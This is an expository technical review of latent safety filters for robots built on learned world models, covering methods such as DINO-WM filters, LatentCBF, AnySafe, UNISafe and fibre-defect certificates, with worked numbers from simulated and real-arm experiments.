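A world model has two parts. The *encoder* compresses an observation, usually camera images and the robot's joint readings, into a latent state z. The *transition model* takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. The latent state z replaces the state s, and the transition model replaces the dynamics f.

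Nakamura and colleagues used the world models Dreamer in simulation and DINO-WM on the real robot. Dreamer learns its latent state partly by reconstructing the camera image from it. DINO-WM keeps a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trains only the transition model, which predicts the encoder's next output from the last three frames.

These latent states are far too large for a grid. The smallest has 544 numbers, so even two points per axis would make about 10^164 grid points. DINO-WM's latent state has about 98,000 numbers per camera.

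### A margin from labelled images

The margin l(z) is a classifier, a small network that should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its training loss is

- max{0, δ − l(z)} for each safe image
- max{0, δ + l(z)} for each image of a failure

With δ = 0.5, a safe image adds 0 to the loss if the network outputs 0.7 and 0.3 if it outputs 0.2. If δ were 0, a network that always output 0 would have a loss of 0.

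For the candy bag, the lead author went through 1,300 recordings and marked the first frame in which a spill was visible. Every later frame counted as a failure. The labeling took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per recording. Failure labels can be used to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, or to help train the world model itself or a separate encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares these options.

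Nakamura and colleagues' margin is a classifier output scaled to the range from −1 to 1, not a distance, so a bag that is about to spill can have almost the same margin as one lying flat on the table. The sign of V still shows whether a spill is avoidable, but its size no longer measures how much room is left before a spill.

### The recursion on imagined rollouts

The recursion has the same form as before:

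V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of the average V(z′) }.

The value is averaged over next states because Dreamer's transition model is random and can predict several next states z′ for the same action. Averaging is less cautious than using the worst case. If an action leads to V = 0.8 with 70% probability and V = −0.8 with 30%, the average is +0.32 and the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples instead. DINO-WM makes a single prediction, so it needs neither.

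Training uses the same reinforcement learning loop and discounted recursion as before, but every rollout takes place inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a random recorded observation, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The current safety policy then acts in the transition model. In the car test below, each rollout lasts at most 25 steps.

Starting from a real observation matters because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers probably doesn't correspond to any scene. The 25-step limit keeps the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. V can still reflect what happens after 25 steps, because the training targets include the critic's own estimates.

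The discount factor is 0.9999. In the earlier example with a constant margin before failure, discounting at this rate would hide only failures more than 6,900 steps away, so it is a minor source of error here.

No further bags have to spill during this training, but the recordings must already contain some spills. Otherwise the transition model can't predict them.

### The Dubins-car test

The standard small test in this field is the *Dubins car*, a vehicle that drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. Its state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so one can compute the true answer on a grid. In this version, the car travels at 1 m/s, either goes straight or turns left or right at 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a disc of radius 0.5 m.

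The tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. A car pointing straight at the centre of the disc avoids it only if the centre of the turning circle is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m from the centre of the disc. By Pythagoras, the car must start turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 m from the disc's centre, about half a metre before the edge.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving, each up to 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The observations were images of 128 by 128 pixels plus the car's heading. They compared the resulting filter with one that learned from the true state, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and settings:

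| | True state | Images |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Safe starts kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The *F1 score* combines the share of states labelled safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the method labels safe. A perfect score is 1, but high scores are easy to get here. A filter that labelled only the disc unsafe, without predicting any future states, would score about 0.96.

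The image-based filter was more cautious and made fewer false safe errors. Its safety policy was slightly worse, crashing ten times from safe starts compared with four for the other filter. Learning from images reduced performance only slightly in this test, but the data covered every action and almost every position.

### When an action is missing from the data

Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter labelled states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape.

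Suppose the car is on course to pass 0.3 m to the right of the disc's centre. By the same geometry, it can avoid the disc by turning right as late as 0.69 m before the centre, but a left turn must begin at least 1.2 m before it. In the half metre between those points, the car can escape only to the right, so a collision looks unavoidable in a model that doesn't represent right turns.

This is the opposite of the brake pedal example, in which a model extrapolated to full braking and predicted an escape that didn't exist. A gap in the data can therefore make a model too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what the network predicts for the missing action. Optimism is more dangerous, but pessimism makes the filter interrupt drivers who were about to turn right. The published evidence for the pessimistic case is a plot of one biased model, without error rates.

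### Toppling blocks

In the next test, a simulated arm had to pick up a green block that stood between two red ones, close to both. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it had to keep them from falling over. A collision-avoidance rule would not work here because it would forbid contact that the task may need.

In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, but the classifier recognised the fallen blocks only at step 28. Both are computed from images, but the classifier detects only the failure set, whereas V estimates the unsafe set, which also includes states where failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided.

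The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling blocks but still toppled them in 36% of runs. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method whose critic estimates the discounted risk of failure. Both used the same world model and classifier:

| 50 runs each | Success | Block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
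| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The failure rate fell from 36% to 20%, or from 18 runs to 10. If the runs were independent and the filter had no effect, a gap this large would occur about one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence that the filter prevents failures. The comparison with SQRL is more convincing. With the stricter SQRL filter, the arm toppled blocks in 11 runs, almost the same number, but the filter also stopped it from finishing in 35 runs.

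### The candy bag

The hardware test used a Franka arm, two cameras and an open bag of Skittles. Of the 1,300 recordings, 1,000 contained random motions, 150 showed the bag being lifted safely and 150 showed spills.

A person first controlled the arm by hand. The filter blocked sharp lifts by the closed end of the bag and slowed sideways movements, but it did not interfere with lifts by the open end. It therefore prevented spills without blocking every movement.

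Nakamura and colleagues then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag had been sealed inside, so nothing fell out and the policy did not learn to avoid lifting it this way. When the bag was open, the policy spilled its contents in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

The filter cut spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, which is the reported 63.6% reduction in violations. (The paper gives the two spill rates as 73.4% and 26.4%, but 4 of 15 is 26.7%.) If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time. The spill rate with the filter is much less certain, since 4 spills in 15 runs is consistent with anything from about 8% to 55%. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four lost a single Skittle and the fourth lost 24% of the bag, whereas the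 unfiltered policy often lost about 85%.

A good task policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder the policy.

The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, although the training data contained only red bags on a wooden table. It didn't prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised a bag of sweets but the transition model predicted the motion of a Skittles bag. Each of these tests replayed one recorded lift, so the results show that the filter can fail but not how often.

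### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

This filter either accepts an action or hands control to the safety policy. The safety policy's objective doesn't include lifting the bag off the table, so the arm may stall. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentCBF, which looks for the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe.

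As with the control barrier functions described earlier, safety may decline only at a limited rate. The corrected action must satisfy

Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε),

where ε is a small safety threshold and α is below 1. With α = 0.9, if V is now 0.5 above the threshold, the action's value must be at least 0.45 above it.

An ordinary classifier margin doesn't work well here. V stays near its maximum until failure is close, so all actions score about the same and the filter can't pick out the slightly safer ones. LatentCBF therefore trains the margin with an extra loss term, which penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value at points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The margin then changes gradually between the two groups, and the method doesn't require more detailed labels. On the Dubins car, this cut the largest jump in the margin between consecutive steps from 1.2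 to 0.17.

Nakamura and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constant of V is at most

L_l · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)},

where L_l is the constant of the margin and L that of the dynamics. A smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth V. The theorem doesn't show that a steep margin always makes V steep, and it requires γL < 1. With γ = 0.9999, that excludes almost every system in which nearby states move apart.

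The second change in LatentCBF is to take half of its training rollouts from a task policy. A critic trained only on the safety policy's actions would have little data on the actions a task policy proposes, such as dragging the bag across the table. The added rollouts make the critic more accurate on the actions the filter evaluates, but the filter is no longer entirely independent of the task.

In simulation, the average correction was 1.1 rad/s, 45% smaller than the 2.0 rad/s of a switching filter with the same smooth margin. It was 27% smaller than the 1.5 rad/s of a switching filter with the old margin. The gap is narrower because the smooth margin led the switching filter to make larger corrections.

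The candy-bag results are much clearer. They cover 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| LatentCBF with the old margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 12 | 48 |

The first two filters prevented every spill, but each of those trials stalled instead. With LatentCBF, most of them ended in successful lifts, though 12 of the 20 trials from the hardest starting position still stalled. Zero spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

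The filter finds its correction by sampling candidate actions and scoring them with the critic, which takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 candidates. Predicting each candidate's outcome with the world model first would be impractical, because 50 candidates exhausted the graphics card's memory.

### Changing the constraint at run time

Each new constraint normally needs a new classifier and a new V. For example, a filter trained to avoid spilling Skittles has not learned to keep them off the left side of the table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one V that takes the constraint as an extra input, given as an image of what must not happen.

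The margin is a threshold minus the similarity between the present scene and the forbidden one. Comparing the raw latent states worked poorly, so a small network called a projector first extracts the features that matter, such as object positions. During training, a random image from the recordings serves as the forbidden scene in each imagined rollout.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from pairs of images that a user considers equivalent. In the robot test, a new pair of this kind had at least a 90% chance of counting as a failure. The guarantee covers the margin but not errors in V.

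The Dubins-car results compare AnySafe, over 50 different constraint images, with a filter trained for one fixed disc:

| | Fixed filter | AnySafe | AnySafe without projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.933 |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 4.1% | 8.2% | 48% |
| Safe starts kept safe | 90.8% | 92.4% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe the first two as comparable because their F1 scores are similar, although the false-safe rate doubled between them. The filter in the last column missed almost half of the unsafe states and still scored 0.933, which again shows that a high F1 score is weak evidence that a filter catches unsafe states.

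Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden regions on a real Franka arm that swept sweets across a table. The sweets came closer to the regions than the threshold distance less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also detected a forbidden region that all of the fixed filters missed, which lay between two of the regions those filters were trained for.

This flexibility requires more detailed labels. The projector learned from object positions in 300 recordings, whereas the candy-bag classifier needed only one marked frame per recording. AnySafe also assumes that the forbidden image resembles something in the training data.

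Stating a constraint in text would be more convenient. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box" in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. In a simulated grasping task with camera images, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. They trained it in an ordinary simulator with true distances as margins, so the results don't show whether imagined rollouts would be good enough to train one.

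The same paper tests whether a vision-language model can label the images, as Nakamura and colleagues had proposed for the candy bag. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall of the eleven models tested, but it recognised only 56.4% of the failures, compared with 95.2% of the safe images. A margin trained on such labels would treat many failures as safe, and this error would carry over into V. Newer models may do better, but for now a person should check the labels.

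### One filter for several robots

A filter for one arm may not work for another, because the same hand movement can swing a longer arm's elbow into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single V and safety policy for several two-armed robots. The latent state contains one vector for each moving part, so the same network can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

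The CrossSafe filter was trained on four simulated robots and tested on a fifth, with each of the five left out in turn. Without a filter, the robots hit an added obstacle in 64.1% of episodes. CrossSafe reduced this to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the robot left out. Task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the robot left out.

The filter transferred unevenly. It reduced collisions from 66.0% to 60.4% on a Franka robot with seven joints per arm, even though all the training robots had six. On a robot called Piper, it raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%.

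Some of the remaining collisions may be due to the low discount factor (γ = 0.9), because the filter intervened only when the critic's value was negative. In the earlier constant-margin example, a filter with this γ missed any failure seven or more steps away. At CrossSafe's 25 steps per second, seven steps is about 0.3 seconds, which leaves little time to stop a moving arm. Like the language filter, CrossSafe used true distances and a simulator instead of imagined rollouts, and nobody has yet tested it on real robots.

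### Language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same recursion to agents built on language models. The latent state is the model's representation of the text so far, instead of camera images, and an action is a piece of text. The margin comes from an action's consequences in a simulated world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.

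Most guardrails for language models block outputs that look harmful. This doesn't help when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, because refusing to answer also leads to a crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a small language model to provide both V and a safety policy that suggests a better action.

In a driving task described entirely in text, the safety policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a policy with access to the true state. The sign of V was almost always right (F1 score of 0.99), but the filter flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own safety policy then failed to recover. It missed the rest because V reflected what a good driver could still do, and the learned policy did not drive that well.

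A guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash helped little, even when paired with a capable recovery policy. It identified the failure set but not the unsafe set, so it usually triggered recovery too late.

The second task was to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The model with safety training succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, and the same model without it succeeded on five. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training, also succeeded on seven. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these results. The distance from a budget is also an unusually easy safety margin to compute, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for such agents have no simulator that reliably detects whether harm has occurred.

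## What the latent state leaves out

A photograph of a wall 10 m ahead looks the same whether the car is travelling at 8 m/s or 10 m/s, but the safety value V is 2 m at 8 m/s and −2.5 m at 10 m/s. If a world model encodes one photograph at a time, both speeds produce the same latent state, so any function of the latent state gives the same V for both. That V has the wrong sign at one of the speeds, and more training cannot correct it.

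More photographs of walls don't fix this problem, because the two situations differ only in something the latent state doesn't contain. More data can help when the problem is a wrong prediction. For example, when the candy-bag filter failed on stiffer bags, recordings of those bags might have improved the transition model. The Dubins-car test could not reveal the problem of missing information, because the car's speed was constant and the filter received its heading along with the image.

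In practice, latent states often omit speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained three kinds of world model on simple simulated systems, then trained small networks to read positions and speeds from the latent states. Positions were usually easy to recover, but speeds were harder. For a cart with a pole on top, two of the models had speed errors of 10% to 11% when they received three images at a time and about 130% when they received one. On this scale, 100% is the error of a control with shuffled answers. Adding the true speeds to one of these models cut the error to about 2% but barely changed how well it did the task. A robot's success at its task is therefore weak evidence that its latent state contains speed.

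### Unseen or discarded

Information can be lost in the sensor or in the encoder. A colour camera doesn't measure temperature, so no encoder can recover the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot and cold. An encoder can also drop an obstacle that is plainly visible in the image. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can help only with the obstacle, because two situations with identical observations have identical latent states under every encoder. Detecting whether the pan is hot requires another sensor, or perhaps a memory of how long it has been on the stove.

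Some missing information doesn't affect safety. A camera may be unable to tell brick from painted concrete, but the car has to stop for both. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about visual ambiguity.

An encoder can drop important information because the usual training loss doesn't require the encoder to keep it. Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent state, with an extra loss term that keeps the latent states spread out so that the encoder can't map every image to the same point. Suppose a system has two variables, one that halves at every step and one that doubles. If the encoder keeps only the first, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly by halving the current one. The second variable can grow from 0.01 to more than 10 in ten steps without affecting the latent state. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving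 Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that both parts of the loss can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every growing direction of this kind.

Their remedy is to add a training loss, for which another network reconstructs the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short recording. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, they prove that exact reconstruction is possible only if the encoder keeps every direction the actions can reach in that time. In a simulated balancing task, a linear controller based on the latent state succeeded in none of ten trials without the loss and in all ten with it. More flexible planners succeeded in at least nine of ten without the loss, so the original latent state already contained much of what they needed. The loss does little to preserve information about things the actions can't move, such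 as a fixed obstacle.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the camera misses something that safety depends on. In their first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. They trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings. Each filter was tested in 20 trials. The filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials. The colour-only filter often took over early enough, but its safety policy then left the pan on the hotplate.

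A safety policy can learn to avoid the visible signs of a failure without preventing the failure itself. In a simulation, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot plate, but colour images show burn marks only after it has left. With only colour images, the policy learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without appearing burnt. With infrared images, the policy learned to drive the vehicle off before it overheated.

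In the second real task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle held rice beforehand. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

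Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an *estimation gap* because the image doesn't show whether the system is failing now. They call the rice problem a *prediction gap*. To detect estimation gaps, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. For the wax, the estimate was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared. The accuracy of a simple classifier differed much less, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. For the rice, colour images scored 96% on the uncertainty measure, because it covers only whether the system is failing now. Finding a prediction gap requires comparing predicted outcomes with what happens later.

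A third world model for the wax task received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images too. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. But it could not determine when to act, and took over earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The extra training apparently taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax, but the colour images did not show the wax's current temperature.

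For the rice, conformal calibration set how high the predicted spill probability could be before the filter stopped the pour. With a target of letting through at most 12% of spills, the limit was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. Calibration gave both filters the same false-safe rate, 14% of pours from full bottles, but it did so by making the camera-only filter refuse more safe pours. That filter allowed only 18% of the harmless pours from empty bottles, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

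A controller can also prepare for the worst value of the hidden quantity. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) consider a robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate without knowing how much oil is on the spatula. If the same motion had different results in the recordings, a probabilistic world model predicts a range of next latent states. Their method searches that range for the worst plausible state, using calibration and a check for unfamiliar latent states to rule out impossible futures. In tests with a real arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. This approach depends on the recordings containing enough variation in the hidden quantity.

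### The overlap

Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because of its latent state. They label each recorded action safe if the robot can still avoid failure by braking afterwards. Since two images almost never produce the same latent numbers, they group similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

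For example, suppose there are 100 safe and 20 unsafe actions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

The safe actions in B, C and D share a cell with unsafe ones, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100 = 50%.

Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions must refuse B, C and D, and therefore at least 50 safe actions. It refuses exactly 50 if it accepts everything in A. The same argument works for any table, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

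The overlap is sensitive to rare events. The single unsafe action in B accounts for 30 of the 50 refusals, so a filter allowed to miss one unsafe action in 20 would need to refuse only 20% of the safe ones. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the overlap is useful only for comparing latent states at the same resolution. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap.

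### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In their simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block appears in a random place in each episode. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

The first filter uses the planner's latent state, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels. For the second, the researchers added the safety labels to the world model's training. For the third, they trained a separate safety encoder on the safety labels and the braking time, and left the planner's world model unchanged. Such an encoder can also start from a network that already recognises general images. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and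 colleagues, 2025) investigates this approach.

All three filters used a threshold calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions:

| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions caused by the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
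| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

To test whether the encoders retained the block's position, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position. The same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes. It rejected the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. With joint training, the filter distinguished the scenes in 10% of the pairs, and with a separate encoder it did so in 86%. The planner's world model had been trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, which evidently did not preserve the block's position.

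Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall collisions, at most 1%, largely because they so often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

Missing information explains only part of the difference in refusals. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the full state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. The separate encoder probably also made it easier for a small classifier to learn which actions are safe.

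### A 2% bound that allows 15%

The filter on the planner's latent state met its bound of accepting at most 2% of unsafe actions overall, yet it accepted 15% of those caused by the block. Both can be true because most unsafe actions in the maze involve walls. If the block causes a tenth of the unsafe actions, accepting 15% of these adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, so the filter can still meet the bound if it rejects nearly all the others.

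If the block caused half of the unsafe actions, the same filter would accept at least 7.5% of all unsafe actions, and the original calibration would no longer apply. An engineer could calibrate on block collisions alone, but without information about the block's position, the filter could meet a strict bound only by also rejecting many safe actions. Reporting the error rate for each cause of failure is therefore worthwhile, especially for causes that the sensors or encoder might miss.

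The experiment covers one environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. Joint training might do better with a different weight on the safety labels. The planner results come from only 109 episodes with a reachable goal. In those episodes, the separate encoder used a different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions in the earlier test. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't strictly apply to actions proposed by the planner.

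### When a latent certificate applies to the real system

Even a proof about the latent state can fail to guarantee that the robot is safe. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what the proof needs when the latent model is slightly wrong. Let B be a control barrier function on the latent state. In the latent model, the controller keeps B from falling faster than αB per second. Let γ be the largest difference between the latent state's real velocity and the one the model predicts, and let L be the steepest slope of B. The real system then satisfies

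rate of change of B ≥ −αB − Lγ.

At B = −Lγ/α the right-hand side is zero, so B can't fall any further. The engineer therefore needs a safety margin of Lγ/α.

In the example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The latent state keeps their relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading, which takes three numbers instead of six. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller's target distance is 5. In a simulation where a disturbance pushed the vehicles toward each other, they stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

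The proof also requires that no unsafe state has a latent state in the certified region. This is easy to check for the vehicles because the latent state contains their distance, but a learned encoder may map safe and unsafe states to the same latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) therefore add a second margin in *Latent Safety Filters*. They call the set of all states with the same latent state a *fibre*, and choose one reference state on it. The *fibre defect* is how far the safety value of any other state on the fibre can fall below that of the reference state.

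Suppose the photograph shows the wall at 10 m and the car's speed could be anything up to 10 m/s. The worst case is a car at 10 m/s, for which V = −2.5 m. If the reference is the car at 8 m/s, for which V = 2 m, the fibre defect is the difference, 4.5 m. Subtracting the defect treats every car as if it were travelling at 10 m/s, so a photograph counts as safe only if the wall is at least 12.5 m away.

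If B never exceeds the true safety at the reference states, true safety stays above −(Lγ/α + D), where D is the largest fibre defect. To keep it above zero, the engineer must build both margins, Lγ/α and D, into B and recheck the barrier condition.

No finite safety margin is enough if a quantity missing from the latent state can grow without limit and keep reducing safety. Suppose an encoder keeps the angle and angular velocity of a pole balanced on a cart but drops the cart's position. The cart must stay within 2 m of the middle of its track. Mootz and colleagues simulated two such carts whose latent states were identical throughout. One ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds. The latent model predicted the latent states perfectly in both runs, and no monitor that receives only latent states and actions could have distinguished them.

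A certificate can still exist if the hidden quantity, or its effect on safety, stays within limits. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, a certificate with a finite margin is possible exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows by itself.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The extra loss cut the median estimated fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss still had a region that counted as safe, but none of the 29 usable encoders without it did. The model error did not reflect this difference and was, if anything, slightly larger with the extra loss.

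These margins are estimates from samples, so they don't certify any of the encoders. The encoders also received the true state instead of images. The theory assumes that the latent state depends only on the present state, so it doesn't yet cover world models like Dreamer, whose latent state also depends on earlier images.

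## When imagined rollouts are wrong

Even when a latent state contains everything that safety depends on, the computed safety value can be wrong because the transition model may predict the wrong future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a Dubins car must avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle, but none of the training recordings shows it entering the rectangle. In imagined rollouts where the car drives into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place in the next frame.

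The safety value V is then trained on this jump. The imagined margin never turns negative, so V is positive in front of the rectangle and the filter lets the real car drive into it. A similar jump can also hide a hazard that is in the model's training data, such as the disc, when the car approaches it along an unfamiliar path. Researchers call such predictions *hallucinations* because they look plausible but don't match what would really happen.

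### Why the predicted state looks normal

To detect the jump, a check has to consider the previous state and the action, not only whether the predicted latent state resembles the training data. The model has placed the car where cars often appear in that data, so the predicted scene is ordinary and only the step leading to it is unusual.

Seo and colleagues compared such checks on a Dubins car that fails if it strays more than 0.6 m from a centre line. The 1,000 training recordings never crossed that limit, so the filter could infer the hazard only from its unfamiliarity:

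| What the filter checks | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Safe starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the predicted latent state is | 44% | 1% | 64% |
| How common the present latent state and action are | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| How much several predictions disagree | 5% | 7% | 97% |

### Treating disagreement as failure

The last row is UNISafe, the method that Seo and colleagues propose. It uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting parameters. The networks should agree where the recordings determine the answer and differ elsewhere. The method works as follows:

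1. Keep the world model fixed, and train five or ten small networks to predict its next latent state. Each network returns a prediction and a spread.
2. For a given latent state and action, compute the disagreement u. This is the spread of all the predictions combined minus the average spread of the individual ones, with both measured as entropy.
3. Set a threshold τ from held-out recordings.
4. Replace the margin l(z) with min{l(z), κ(τ − u)}, where κ is a positive constant.
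5. Solve the usual discounted recursion inside the world model with this new margin.

The subtraction in step 2 separates uncertainty about the dynamics from randomness in the outcome. Suppose all the networks predict that a pushed block will slide 20 cm, give or take 5 cm. Then u is zero because their predictions are identical. If they instead predict 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 cm, each give or take 1 cm, u is large.

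Under the new margin, an unfamiliar transition counts as a failure. The recursion carries the effect of that failure back to earlier states, so the safety policy learns to steer the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar transitions. If disagreement exceeds τ even for the safety policy's action, the robot can stop and ask for help.

The method sets the threshold τ by conformal calibration. It finds the 95th percentile of u in each of 100 held-out recordings and sets τ to the 96th smallest of these values. With at least 95% probability, a new recording from the same source has at most 5% of its transitions above τ. This limits false alarms but not the share of hallucinations that the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar hazards. In the centre-line test, raising τ by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states labelled safe from 5% to 56%.

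In a larger test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simple variance instead of u | 54% | 18% | 28% |

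The simple variance doesn't separate ignorance from randomness. Using it prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, while the plain filter overrode 7%.

How often UNISafe leaves runs unfinished also depends on the task policy. With a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction, failures fell from 58% to 31% and unfinished runs rose from 25% to 31%.

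Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

UNISafe's advantage disappears when the data cover the hazard. In another Dubins-car test, the recordings came from 1,000 cautious drives plus a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, the plain filter labelled 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe mislabelled 5%. With 500 or more, the two filters were equally accurate.

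### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

UNISafe assumes that gaps in a model's knowledge can be detected from the model itself. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) offers the broadest evidence for this. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from gaps in the data, and they tested this by training a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks.

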